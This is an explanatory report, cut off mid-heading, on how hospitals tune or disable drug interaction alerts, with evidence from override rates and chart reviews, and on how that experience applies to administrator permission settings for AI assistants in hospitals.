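# Deciding Which AI Assistant Capabilities to Disable in High-Stakes Organizations

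## How hospital alerts and AI assistants can be restricted

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers questions and carries out requests written in ordinary language. Hospitals, banks and public agencies are connecting these assistants to their own records and messaging systems, and administrators have to decide what the assistants may do. Hospitals have faced similar decisions for decades with clinical decision support (CDS), software in the patient record that warns, reminds or advises clinicians as they work. They have had to choose which warnings to show, which to make binding and which to switch off.

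Suppose a vendor offers a hospital an assistant that can read patient records, search the web, draft notes, send messages to patients, place orders for drugs and tests, and run code. Each of these is a capability, meaning something the assistant can do and an administrator can allow or forbid. The hospital needs a setting for each one, and a setting that is sensible for drafting notes may be reckless for placing orders.

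The capabilities differ most in whether they only produce text or also take actions. An error in an assistant's summary of a record does no harm until somebody relies on it. An assistant that sends messages or places orders is an AI agent, meaning that it takes actions through software tools as well as answering questions. If it orders the wrong dose, the order can reach the pharmacy before anyone has read it. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, treats this ability to act as the important difference between agents and earlier generative models, because an agent directly affects the systems it connects to.

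Selective disabling means switching off some alerts or capabilities and keeping the rest, rather than accepting or refusing the whole package. Hospitals have done this with one type of warning in particular.

### How a drug interaction alert comes about

A drug interaction alert is a clinical decision support (CDS) warning that two of a patient's drugs may be harmful when taken together. It appears while a clinician prescribes or dispenses a drug. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, the alert describes the interaction and the possible harm, and often includes advice to monitor the patient, change a dose or stop one of the drugs.

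Every drug interaction alert starts from a database of drug pairs, usually a commercial one, in which the publisher rates each pair by severity. Publishers use different scales. *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions* lists the five levels in Lexi-Interact, a widely used database: X (avoid the combination), D (consider changing the therapy), C (monitor), B (no action needed) and A (no known interaction). If a hospital showed clinicians a pop-up for every pair rated B or more severe, it would interrupt them over pairs that the publisher itself rates as needing no action.

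A hospital can restrict drug interaction alerts by setting a severity threshold. At Wan-Fang Hospital in Taipei, the committee responsible for drug policy built its own list of interacting drug pairs from the drugs the hospital used, its clinicians' suggestions and commercial references. It classified the pairs as severe, moderate or mild, then left out most of the mild ones to avoid producing too many alerts, according to *Detection of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions for Outpatients across Hospitals*. The committee wanted to prevent alert fatigue, in which prescribers pay less attention to alerts because there are so many of little relevance, and may dismiss important warnings along with trivial ones.

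A threshold also determines how a warning appears. An interruptive alert stops the user until they respond, while a passive alert only displays information. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) describes how University Hospitals Leuven, a Belgian teaching hospital with 1,995 beds, uses both. Its commercial database sorts interacting drug pairs into eight severity categories, with 1 the most serious. A working group of physicians and pharmacists reviews the pairs in categories 1 to 3 and reclassifies them as "very severe", "severe" or "other", based on the evidence for each interaction and how bad its consequences could be. Pairs in categories 4 to 8 go straight into "other". A very severe pair produces an interruptive alert, and to go ahead the prescriber must type a reason and confirm it with a password.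 A severe pair produces a pop-up that requires no reason. Other pairs produce only an information bar in the ordering screen, which the prescriber can ignore.

Suppose a doctor switches a Leuven patient from heparin injections, which prevent clots, to an anticoagulant tablet. Taking the two drugs together could cause dangerous bleeding, and the hospital rates the interaction as very severe. When the doctor enters the tablet, the software checks for interacting drugs prescribed within seven days before or after. It finds the heparin and raises an alert, even if the doctor has already stopped the injections and the patient will never receive both drugs. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which means continuing despite it. To override it, the doctor types that the patient is not taking both drugs and enters a password. An override is appropriate if reviewers judge that the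 action was right for the patient, as it would be here.

Leuven supplements the on-screen warning with a second check. Every day except Sunday, a clinical pharmacist reviews the reasons prescribers gave for overriding very severe alerts. If the pharmacist thinks the interaction matters for that patient, they add a recommendation to the record, and they also phone the physician when the risk is potentially severe.

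Some systems are less strict than Leuven's, and others are stricter. *Translation of evidence into kidney transplant clinical practice* describes a kidney transplant system that reserved pop-ups for a few kinds of recommendation and did not require physicians to respond to them. The strictest restriction is a hard stop, a block the user cannot click past. Some hospitals use a nearly hard stop, which a prescriber can pass only by taking an outside step such as calling the pharmacy. Leuven's password requirement is milder than both kinds of stop because the prescriber can still complete the order on the same screen without anyone else's consent.

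### Who can change an alert

An individual prescriber usually cannot change the rules that produce an alert. The database publisher rates the drug pairs, and the hospital decides what to do with the ratings. At Partners HealthCare, a hospital network in Boston, the rules came from commercial databases, and an internal content committee reviewed and approved them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that the network had about 5,000 active rules. Wan-Fang's committee settled on 360 drug pairs. The two institutions started from similar reference works, and much of the difference comes from local decisions about what deserves a warning.

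Information technology staff then put the committee's decision into the software. US certification rules for health software reflect this division of labor. Under eCFR's *ONC certification criteria for Health IT*, the text of those rules, certified software must warn of drug interactions and allergies before a medication order is completed and acted upon. It must also let the hospital adjust the severity level of interaction warnings, but only a specific set of identified users or system administrators may do so. Certification is voluntary for developers. The responsible federal office has recently cut many of its other requirements, but ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* does not list interaction checks among the proposed changes, and no heading in the October 2026 final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), deals with them.

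An AI assistant needs the same arrangement. Someone with clinical knowledge has to judge which actions are dangerous, someone with system access has to enter the settings, and the people who work under the settings should not be able to loosen them under time pressure. Hospitals that run alert review programs already have a committee experienced in this kind of work.

### The range of settings for a capability

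An administrator has options besides on and off. The table lists five settings, from most to least restrictive, and applies each to medication orders.

| Setting | What the assistant may do | With medication orders |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Nothing | Clinicians look up and write every order themselves |
| Read only | Look up information without changing it | The assistant lists the patient's current orders |
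| Draft only | Prepare something that a person must finish and submit | The assistant fills in an order; the clinician checks, signs and submits it |
| Act after approval | Carry out an action once a person has agreed to it | The assistant shows the order and submits it when the clinician approves |
| Act and log | Carry out an action without asking, and keep a record | The assistant submits the order; a pharmacist or auditor can look at it afterward |

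Choosing "act after approval" means gating a capability, or allowing it only when a person approves each use. The person does this through a permission prompt, a request to approve an agent's action before it happens.

A clinician sees the order in both drafting and gating, but the two differ in who submits it. With a draft, the clinician submits the order through the usual ordering screen and sees any interaction alerts the hospital has set. With a gated action, the assistant submits the order through a software connection after the clinician approves it, so the hospital has to check whether its alerts still fire there and whether a person sees them. A clinician who approves the order before an alert appears may not know about the risk.

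"Act and log" depends on oversight, which is the organization's ability to see what a tool did, review it and correct it. A complete log shows what the tool did, but somebody must have time to review it, and only some actions can be corrected. A pharmacist can cancel an order that the pharmacy has not yet filled, but the hospital cannot take back a message with the wrong test result once the patient has read it. Bengio and colleagues list auditability, interruptibility and human oversight as separate principles for managing agents, along with least privilege, the rule that an agent should have no more access than its task requires.

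Some capabilities do not fit all five rows. Web search, for example, has no useful draft stage. Read-only access can also be unsafe, because an assistant that can both read records and search the web could put a patient's details into a search query. OpenAI requires users of its public medical data tool to keep patient identifiers out of their queries for a similar reason. A hospital therefore has to assess capabilities in combination as well as individually.

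OpenAI sells a read-only connection between ChatGPT and Epic, whose software holds patient records for many hospitals. According to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*, clinicians can use it to review notes, medications, conditions and laboratory results that they already have permission to see. The connection cannot update a record, place an order or message a patient. OpenAI set these limits, and the hospital decides only who gets access within them. OpenAI tells hospitals to begin in a test environment with synthetic records, and every clinician signs in to Epic with their own account.

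### One product's administrator controls

Organizations that use Claude, Anthropic's assistant, can set these limits themselves. According to Anthropic's help pages, administrators on the Enterprise plan can create roles and assign them to groups of staff. Each role switches built-in capabilities on or off, including web search, memory across conversations, and code execution. A hospital could allow code execution for its data analysts but not for ward staff.

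Reading records, messaging patients and placing orders would depend on connectors, the links an administrator adds between Claude and outside services such as Slack or Google Drive. Where a connector offers separate tools for separate actions, the administrator can give each tool one of three settings:

- **Always allow** makes the tool available and lets staff choose to skip the confirmation for each use.
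- **Needs approval** makes the tool available, but staff must confirm every use.
- **Blocked** prevents Claude from seeing or using the tool.

These cover most of the range in the table. Blocking every tool that writes or deletes makes a connector read-only. No setting is labeled "draft only", but an administrator could get the same effect by allowing the tool that creates drafts and blocking the one that sends them, if the connector has separate tools for each.

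The organization also sets a policy for each tool, and Claude applies either that policy or the role's setting, whichever is stricter. If the hospital's policy for an ordering tool is "Needs approval", no role can change it to "Always allow". But a nurse who belongs to two groups gets the more permissive of the two roles, so an administrator cannot use one role to remove a capability that another grants. If nobody should have a capability, the organization has to turn it off for everyone.

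Staff find restricted features grayed out or missing, sometimes with a message to contact an administrator. They cannot tell whether a tool is blocked for the whole hospital or only for their group. The connector settings also do not apply to connectors that staff run locally on their own machines.

Hospitals need to keep reviewing their settings because products change, and an assistant could gain capabilities that nobody at the hospital has discussed. A Claude role set to "All capabilities" gains new ones as Anthropic releases them, whereas a role limited to selected capabilities does not. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, ChatGPT administrators can enable all of an app's future actions, enable only those that read, or leave them all disabled.

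OpenAI also has separate controls for who may use an app, which actions the app offers, and when ChatGPT must ask first. One approval setting allows low-risk actions automatically, while higher-risk actions may require confirmation or be refused. This resembles the severity threshold in an alert system, except that at Leuven the hospital's own committee reviewed the drug pairs. Activity logs can include the request an app received and related response information, but coverage varies by app and plan, and OpenAI advises administrators to confirm it before relying on the logs for compliance. A hospital that chooses "act and log" without checking coverage may end up with actions that are not logged.

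In its course for administrators, Anthropic recommends starting most groups with read-only access and adding write access once a workflow has shown a need for it and the person responsible for data risk has signed off. In its example company, every group can read the shared drive, and the engineers, who file tickets all day, can also write to the ticket tracker. Anthropic also warns that withdrawing access breaks workflows that staff have built on it. An administrator can reverse the setting in minutes, but a ward that has reorganized its mornings around the assistant needs longer to adjust. This favors starting with narrow access, though staff who need a missing capability may look for it elsewhere.

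### How far the comparison reaches

Hospitals' experience with alerts is useful for deciding how to restrict AI assistants because the two have enough in common. An interruptive alert resembles a permission prompt because both interrupt a task and rely on the user's attention. Too many prompts may lead to approval fatigue, the counterpart of alert fatigue. A hard stop resembles a disabled capability because the user can't override either one.

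Staff also respond in similar ways when a restriction in either system gets in the way of their work. A workaround is an informal way to bypass a step the system requires, such as entering a drug as free text so that the software doesn't recognize it. Shadow use is the use of AI tools for work without the organization's approval. For example, a clinician who cannot get a discharge letter from the hospital's assistant may paste the notes into a personal account on another one. A workaround inside the record system usually leaves some trace there, but shadow use can take patient information to a place where the hospital has no oversight.

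Alerts and permission prompts differ in who does the checking. An alert appears when software checks an order that a clinician has written. The clinician knows the patient and the reason for the order, so dismissing a poor warning may take only a second's thought. With a permission prompt, the clinician checks an action that software has prepared, and may first have to work out what the assistant is about to do and why. An interaction alert also appears only because a particular pair of drugs is on a list, whereas a simple permission prompt appears every time the assistant uses a tool, even if the action is harmless.

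A larger difference is that switching off an alert loosens control by removing a check, whereas switching off an assistant's capability tightens control by removing a tool. Without a drug-interaction alert, the clinician can still prescribe both drugs, with one fewer safeguard. If the assistant can no longer place orders, a person has to do it, and may be slower or make different kinds of mistakes. A hospital that retired a group of alerts and saw no increase in harm would have learned that those alerts were preventing little harm, but not whether taking ordering away from an assistant would cause delays or new errors.

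Switching off a hospital alert is most like removing an AI assistant's permission prompt, which moves a capability from "act after approval" to "act and log". Disabling a capability is more like adding a hard stop, but it restricts more. A prescriber who meets a hard stop on one drug combination can still order anything else, while an assistant whose ordering capability is disabled can't order any drug for any patient.

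Hospital evidence about how alerts affect attention applies more readily to AI assistants than hospital evidence about harm. People who see forty irrelevant interruptions in a shift are likely to react similarly whether the interruptions come from a drug database or an AI agent. Harm, however, depends on the quality of the orders being checked. When a hospital silences a drug-interaction alert, trained prescribers still write the orders, so the results are poor evidence of what would happen if an assistant wrote them.

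## What alert logs show about overrides

When an alert appears, the record system normally stores which alert it was, who saw it and whether they went ahead with the order. Researchers can use these logs to count overrides over years of ordinary work. The override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians override, is easy to calculate and is a common measure of how well an alert performs. A hospital needs more than this number to decide whether to keep an alert.

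### How often clinicians override alerts

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, and Van De Sijpe and colleagues still cited that range in 2022. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar range across 23 studies, from 46.2% to 96.2%.

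Karen Nanji, of the anesthesia department at Massachusetts General Hospital, led two studies that compared many types of alert. In the outpatient study, providers overrode 82,889 of 157,483 alerts (53%), according to HealthExec's *Study*, a news report on the research. They most often overrode suggestions to substitute a drug from the preferred list (85.0%), followed by recommendations based on the patient's age (79.0%), kidney function (78.0%) and recorded allergies (77.4%).

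The inpatient study covered three years at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts combined. Poly and colleagues report a lower overall rate for this study, 46.2%, possibly because they counted more types of alert.

Prescribers at Leuven, the Belgian hospital that asks for a typed reason and a password, still overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts over two years. Prescribing a newer anticoagulant tablet with another anticoagulant caused 49.8% of the alerts. Most of these were false alarms in patients switching from one drug to the other, as in the earlier heparin example.

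A few alerts can account for a large share of overrides elsewhere too. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, excluding drug interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven of the 1,500 produced nearly half of all overrides.

Fixing one of these busy alerts can help clinicians a lot without changing the override rate much. If Leuven eliminated every alert for the anticoagulant pairing, its prescribers would see half as many very severe alerts, but they would still override about 84% of those that remained. A hospital that judged the fix by its override rate would conclude that little had improved.

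### How reviewers judge whether an override was appropriate

Researchers review patients' charts to judge whether clinicians were right to override alerts. In the usual method, as Poly and colleagues describe it, physicians, pharmacists and nurses jointly write criteria for each type of alert, based on guidelines, earlier research and their own experience. Reviewers then compare the chart and the clinician's stated reason with the criteria, and settle disagreements by discussion.

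Reviewers need the patient's chart to judge whether an override was appropriate. Suppose a patient's record lists an allergy to a tablet that combines oxycodone and acetaminophen, and a doctor orders acetaminophen alone. The software matches the ingredient and raises an alert, which the doctor overrides. The log records only that the doctor dismissed an allergy warning. If the chart shows that the patient has taken acetaminophen before without a reaction, the reviewer judges the override appropriate.

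Reviewers who use the same criteria usually agree. Poly and colleagues report kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. But reviewers can agree completely while using criteria that another hospital would reject.

The share of overrides judged appropriate also depends on which cases are reviewed. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts in primary care, all by the 62 providers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68.2% appropriate. Poly and colleagues list only 12% for interaction alerts in Nanji's outpatient study, which covered the same three years. Differences in clinicians' behavior seem unlikely to explain a gap that large, so a hospital should be cautious about using another hospital's appropriateness rate.

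An appropriate override also doesn't prove that the alert was useless. Reviewers commonly accept "will monitor as recommended" as a good reason to continue with two interacting drugs. The doctor may have already planned the monitoring, but if the alert prompted it, the alert helped the patient even though it appears in the log as overridden.

### A worked example with 1,000 alerts

An override rate doesn't show how many overrides were appropriate. In Nanji's inpatient figures, clinicians overrode 733 of every 1,000 alerts and accepted 267. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate, which gives roughly 440 appropriate overrides and 293 inappropriate ones. The table repeats the calculation for three types of alert, using rates from Poly and colleagues.

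| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts | Accepted alerts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types (approximate) | 440 | 293 | 267 |
| Allergy | 790 | 29 | 181 |
| Drug interaction | 423 | 259 | 318 |
| Duplicate drug | 509 | 10 | 481 |

The top row is approximate because it combines two groups of alerts. The 73.3% override rate covers the three types in the table, while the 60% appears to include kidney and age recommendations too. Reviewers judged 2.2% of kidney overrides and 26.4% of age overrides appropriate, which lowers the average.

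Clinicians overrode allergy alerts more often than interaction alerts, but they inappropriately overrode about nine times as many interaction alerts. A hospital that removed alerts in order of override rate would remove allergy alerts first. Most of those were unnecessary, but the hospital would also lose the 181 per 1,000 that clinicians accepted, some of which may have prevented an allergic reaction.

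A hospital can't count every accepted alert as an error prevented, though, because a doctor may accept a mistaken alert and give the patient a worse drug. According to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary by a US government patient-safety site, medication alerts may improve adherence to recommended treatments but have yet to improve clinical outcomes. To know what harm switching off an alert would cause, a hospital has to find out what happened after clinicians accepted it.

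### Why a high override rate does not settle the matter

Providers in Nanji's outpatient study overrode 77.4% of allergy alerts and 78.0% of kidney alerts. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* reports that reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12% of the kidney overrides. The allergy alerts needed better targeting. Providers should have followed most of the kidney alerts they overrode, so switching those alerts off would have removed a sound warning.

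*Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* similarly reports that prescribers overrode 78.2% of kidney alerts, and that reviewers found only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides appropriate. The 40 prescribers who each triggered more than 20 alerts overrode 90.5% of them, while the rest overrode about 70%. Frequent alerts may have made the 40 prescribers less attentive, but they may also have treated different patients.

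The same problem appears among alerts in the same severity category. Leuven's prescribers overrode 92.4% of alerts for one large group of anticoagulant pairings, and also 92.4% of alerts about drugs that speed up a liver enzyme and so weaken other medicines. Pharmacists who reviewed a portion of the overrides recommended a change in 1.1% of the anticoagulant cases and 17.8% of the enzyme cases. Removing both alerts because of their override rate would discard a fairly useful warning along with a mostly false one.

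Even the anticoagulant alert was sometimes correct about a real danger. Leuven's pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides across all the alert's anticoagulant pairings and found 88 in which the patient was still due to receive both drugs. The physicians accepted the pharmacists' recommendation every time. Checking for other anticoagulants over a shorter period could remove many of the false alerts and still identify patients like these.

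Some alerts with very high override rates need to be repaired. At Mayo, nurses took no action on 98% of alerts to arrange a suicide assessment. The hospital's expert panel found that diagnoses such as depression on a patient's long-term problem list triggered the alert, whatever the reason for admission. The alert also gave nurses no way to act on it directly. The hospital could correct both faults and still check for suicide risk.

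Approval rates for an AI agent's permission prompts are ambiguous in the same way. Staff may approve nearly everything because the agent is reliable or because they have stopped reading the prompts. An administrator would have to examine a sample of approved actions to tell which.

### Inappropriate overrides and patient harm

Poly and colleagues include a study that connects overrides with harm in six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two clinical pharmacists judged 2,448 overrides from 712 patient stays and found 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then searched the charts for injuries the drugs could have caused.

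The researchers found 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After they adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of a drug injury were still about six times as high after an inappropriate override as after an appropriate one. This supports the idea that chart reviewers can identify the riskier overrides.

The figures are based on 56 events, and the reviewers were certain that the drug was responsible in only four. Many of the others were prolonged QT intervals, a change on the heart tracing that can precede a dangerous rhythm. One patient had a cardiac arrest and died some days later. The doctor had overridden an alert about trazodone and ritonavir, but the patient's QT interval was already long on admission, and the reviewers judged that the drugs were possibly responsible. The adjustment may also not have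 fully accounted for sicker patients receiving riskier prescriptions.

The intensive care results also show that better alerts can make overrides look worse. Reviewers judged only 27% of intensive care overrides of kidney alerts appropriate under the hospital's older software, which staff had tailored carefully, but 87.5% after the hospital moved to a commercial system. The new system had added many unimportant alerts about electrolytes such as potassium, and doctors were right to dismiss them. A hospital therefore should not treat the higher figure as a sign that its clinicians had become more careful.

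AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* describes a study of a newly installed commercial system in which clinicians overrode 87% of high-priority alerts, close to Leuven's 88.2%. Chart reviewers considered only 0.5% of these overrides appropriate, a much worse result than at Leuven, where pharmacists saw no need to act on 96.8% of the overrides they reviewed.

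Leuven's reviewers were pharmacists deciding whether to contact a doctor about a current patient, while the other hospital's were researchers judging past decisions from charts. The alerts also differed, since half of Leuven's came from the anticoagulant pairing. We can therefore infer almost nothing from the similar override rates about whether the two hospitals' clinicians were equally careful.

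### When an override requires a call to the pharmacy

A doctor can dismiss an ordinary alert by reflex. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a nearly hard stop at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that makes this much harder. When a doctor orders two drugs that the package inserts say patients should not take together, the software blocks the order. To continue, the doctor must contact a hospital pharmacist for a password that changes daily, then enter it with a reason.

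The system logged 1,449 alerts in a year. Many were repeats from doctors who cancelled an order, then placed it again after thinking about it or learning how the password worked. Others occurred when a doctor prescribed the same pair of drugs to the same patient again at a later visit. After merging these repeats, the researchers had 170 distinct alerts. Doctors cancelled the order in 59 cases and obtained a password to continue in 111, an override rate of 65.3%.

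Inattention is an unlikely explanation for these overrides, because each one took deliberate effort. The most common involved combining statins and fibrates, two kinds of drug that lower blood fats. Doctors went ahead with that combination 35 times and cancelled it eight times, so they were probably weighing each patient's needs rather than following a fixed habit.

The researchers followed the patients' records for up to 28 months and found no harm from the interactions. But with only 111 overrides, a true harm rate of almost 3% could produce no cases by chance. That is about the rate the Boston reviewers found after appropriate overrides in intensive care. The Hokkaido result is reassuring about this hospital's deliberate overrides, but the sample is too small to show that the combinations were safe. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 59 cancellations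 were due to the password.

### What the logs do not record

An alert log may not record why someone overrode an alert, even when the software asks for a reason. At Hokkaido, doctors chose "others" as the reason for nearly every override, despite having to contact a pharmacist first. In the Boston intensive care units, the software did not require a reason for overriding interaction alerts, and doctors gave one only 27.9% of the time.

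Clinicians who value an alert and clinicians who don't could produce identical entries in a log, and interviews can help tell them apart. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* draws on interviews with 15 clinicians at Brigham and Women's. One said false positives were tolerable for more serious problems. A clinician with this view might override a serious alert nearly every time and still want to keep it. Another often disagreed with the hospital's sepsis alert and could not recall it ever catching a new case.

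Logs can also misclassify what the doctor did next. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* reports that many physicians cancelled an order after an alert and then prescribed the same drug again. A simpler count would have recorded these alerts as successes, so the study counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override.

Logs can also record an override when the alert did change the treatment. Some Leuven prescribers overrode a drug interaction alert and explained that they had stopped one of the two drugs when they saw it. In a survey of Leuven physicians, 48.6% said they had changed a prescription because of an interaction alert in the previous three months. Only about one in ten physicians answered, and those who found the alerts useful may have been more likely to reply.

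The reason a doctor gives for overriding an alert may also be a plan that is never carried out. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* that many reasons refer to a future step, such as lowering a dose or ordering a test. The doctor usually has to do this separately after closing the alert. If a log contains "will monitor", a reviewer still has to look for the test result before concluding that anyone monitored the patient.

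### Alerts that stop working without anyone noticing

Clinicians can't override an alert that never appears, so override counts miss this kind of failure. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four failures at Brigham and Women's, two of which involved alerts that no longer appeared when they should have.

One alert reminded doctors to order a yearly thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can disturb the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed, but nobody updated the alert. Existing patients kept the old code and still triggered the alert, so the number of alerts fell only gradually as new patients replaced them. An investigator discovered the fault in February 2013, when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The researchers estimated from the pattern in normal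 periods that 9,774 alerts were missing.

The other alert told doctors to order a lead test for two-year-olds, who must be tested regularly under Massachusetts law. Someone had added conditions about sex and smoking to the rule, apparently by accident, and left their values blank, so no child could qualify. The fault lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 alerts, though probably far fewer children were affected, because the same alert could appear several times in one visit. The manual change log had no record of the edit, and the automatic log was faulty, so the investigators had to restore old backup tapes.

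Staff noticed much sooner when a software upgrade produced too many alerts. One healthy two-month-old boy's record filled with reminders for mammograms and cholesterol tests. Users reported the problem immediately, and the hospital fixed it within days. Users are less likely to report that a useful alert has stopped appearing, because they have little reason to notice it is missing.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the physicians responsible for hospitals' clinical software. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, but only six had found any by reviewing performance reports. The respondents volunteered through a mailing list, so we can't tell from the survey how common such failures are. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues,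 2022) describes nine more cases from several organizations, including alerts that failed to appear. A common cause was confusion over how a patient takes a drug, for example by a route that keeps it out of the bloodstream.

An alert can also become a nuisance without any fault in its code. At Mayo, alerts about mismatches between infections and isolation precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no programming error or recent change to the alert. The hospital had ended its universal masking rule around that time, and the alert was interrupting bedside nurses who thought infection surveillance was someone else's job. The team had to ask staff about the rise because the hospital's dashboards did not show its cause. They recommended limiting the alert to infection control administrators and making it silent.

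To catch failures earlier, the 2016 case series recommends retesting new and existing rules after each change and watching for unexpected rises or falls in the number of alerts. An administrator could similarly test an AI assistant's permission settings after each update by having the assistant attempt a restricted action in a test account and checking that the permission prompt still appears.

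## Where experts agree and disagree on what to switch off

A hospital cannot tell from its logs alone whether an alert is safe to switch off, so it may ask the people who know the drugs and the patients. Clinicians, pharmacists and managers usually agree that there are too many alerts, but they agree much less about which ones to switch off. Their answers depend partly on where they work.

### The Rotterdam study

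Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam introduced electronic prescribing between 2001 and 2006. Physicians complained to Heleen van der Sijs, a project leader for the system, that it produced too many useless alerts, and they admitted that they often overrode them unread. In *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) asked whether the hospital could safely switch off the drug interaction alerts that physicians overrode most. The software could switch an alert off only for the whole hospital, not for a single department.

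In October 2005, physicians in the center's 800-bed general hospital overrode 1,963 interaction alerts of 86 kinds, according to van der Sijs's doctoral thesis, *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009). The researchers picked out the 32 kinds that physicians had overridden more than ten times, then dropped eight that either had no official seriousness rating or concerned the timing of doses. The remaining 24 accounted for 72% of the overrides.

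The researchers then interviewed 24 people, six each from internal medicine, cardiology, surgery and the hospital pharmacy. Each person looked at a printed screenshot of every alert, with its seriousness rating and number of overrides. They said whether the hospital could switch the alert off everywhere without making patients less safe, and why. The interviewer then showed them the alert's complete text and asked again, which changed only 14 of the 576 answers.

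A quarter of the answers (145) favored switching the alert off. No alert had all 24 people in favor of switching it off, and the most votes any alert received was 13. The table shows the votes on seven of the alerts. The seriousness ratings come from the Dutch national drug database and run from A to F, with F the most serious.

| Drug combination | Rating | Overrides in the month | Internists (of 6) | Cardiologists (of 6) | Surgeons (of 6) | Pharmacists (of 6) | Total (of 24) |
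|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective beta-blocker and insulin | B | 160 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Coumarin anticoagulant and amiodarone or propafenone | D | 47 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Beta-blocker and anti-inflammatory painkiller | C | 37 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Potassium and potassium-sparing diuretic | F | 41 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| ACE inhibitor and diuretic | D | 312 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
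| Two drugs that prolong the QT interval | E | 154 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tacrolimus and enzyme inhibitor | D | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Few hospital committees would insist on unanimity, but even a simple majority would have removed only the first alert in the table, and only because all six pharmacists voted to remove it. No alert had a majority for removal among the 18 physicians. The closest, for beta-blockers with anti-inflammatory painkillers, had eight votes.

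Asking about the whole hospital also reduced the number of votes, especially from surgeons. Many physicians said they could not decide for colleagues in other specialties, and 94% of the surgeons' decisions to switch an alert off applied only to surgery.

Alerts with more overrides tended to get more votes to switch them off, with a correlation of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match. Among the important exceptions was the alert for two QT-prolonging drugs, which had the third-highest number of overrides but which nobody wanted to switch off. The votes had no detectable relationship with the alerts' official seriousness ratings.

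The most overridden alert, for ACE inhibitors with diuretics, needed repair. Starting an ACE inhibitor can cause a severe fall in blood pressure in a patient who already takes a diuretic, so the doctor should begin with a low dose. This precaution is unnecessary when a patient who already takes an ACE inhibitor starts a diuretic. The national database recorded this difference, but several Dutch prescribing systems could not use it, and the Rotterdam respondents often described these alerts as false alarms. Software that checked which drug the patient took first could drop the false alarms and keep the useful warning.

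### Reasons for switching an alert off

Respondents' most common argument for switching off an alert was that prescribers already knew about the drug interaction (57 times). They also said that staff already monitored its effects (47 times), that the interaction was not serious (41 times), and that doctors combined the drugs on purpose or as normal practice (38 times).

Van der Sijs doubted that knowing about a drug interaction is enough protection. A doctor who knows the interaction well can still forget that a patient takes the other drug. In a British study that the thesis cites, 57% of prescribing errors came from doctors who had a suitable plan but carried it out wrongly because they were busy or had been interrupted.

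Doctors who call an alert well known, as some did in Rotterdam, may also remember little of what it says. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One described reading an alert properly the first time, then forgetting by the next day which drugs it mentioned and remembering only that it was "not relevant to me".

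Some of the Rotterdam respondents judged an interaction not serious because they had never seen it harm anyone, but one clinician may never see a rare reaction that occurs every year in a large hospital. Respondents mentioned higher-risk patients only eight times, always as a reason to keep the alert.

Doctors who combine two drugs on purpose do not need the warning, but their colleagues may. A cardiologist may prescribe a beta-blocker with verapamil to slow a patient's heart, but the same pair could harm a patient whose doctor did not intend that effect. Other combinations arise when doctors in different departments prescribe separately. A urologist may prescribe an alpha-blocker for an enlarged prostate to a patient whose internist prescribes a beta-blocker and may know little about alpha-blockers.

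Respondents also said 33 times that an alert required no action, although the national database had classified all 24 alerts as requiring action. Residents gave this reason more often than specialists did. Van der Sijs thought this reflected a risk earlier researchers had raised, that the clinicians who most need an alert would be the ones to turn it off.

### How safety depends on the ward

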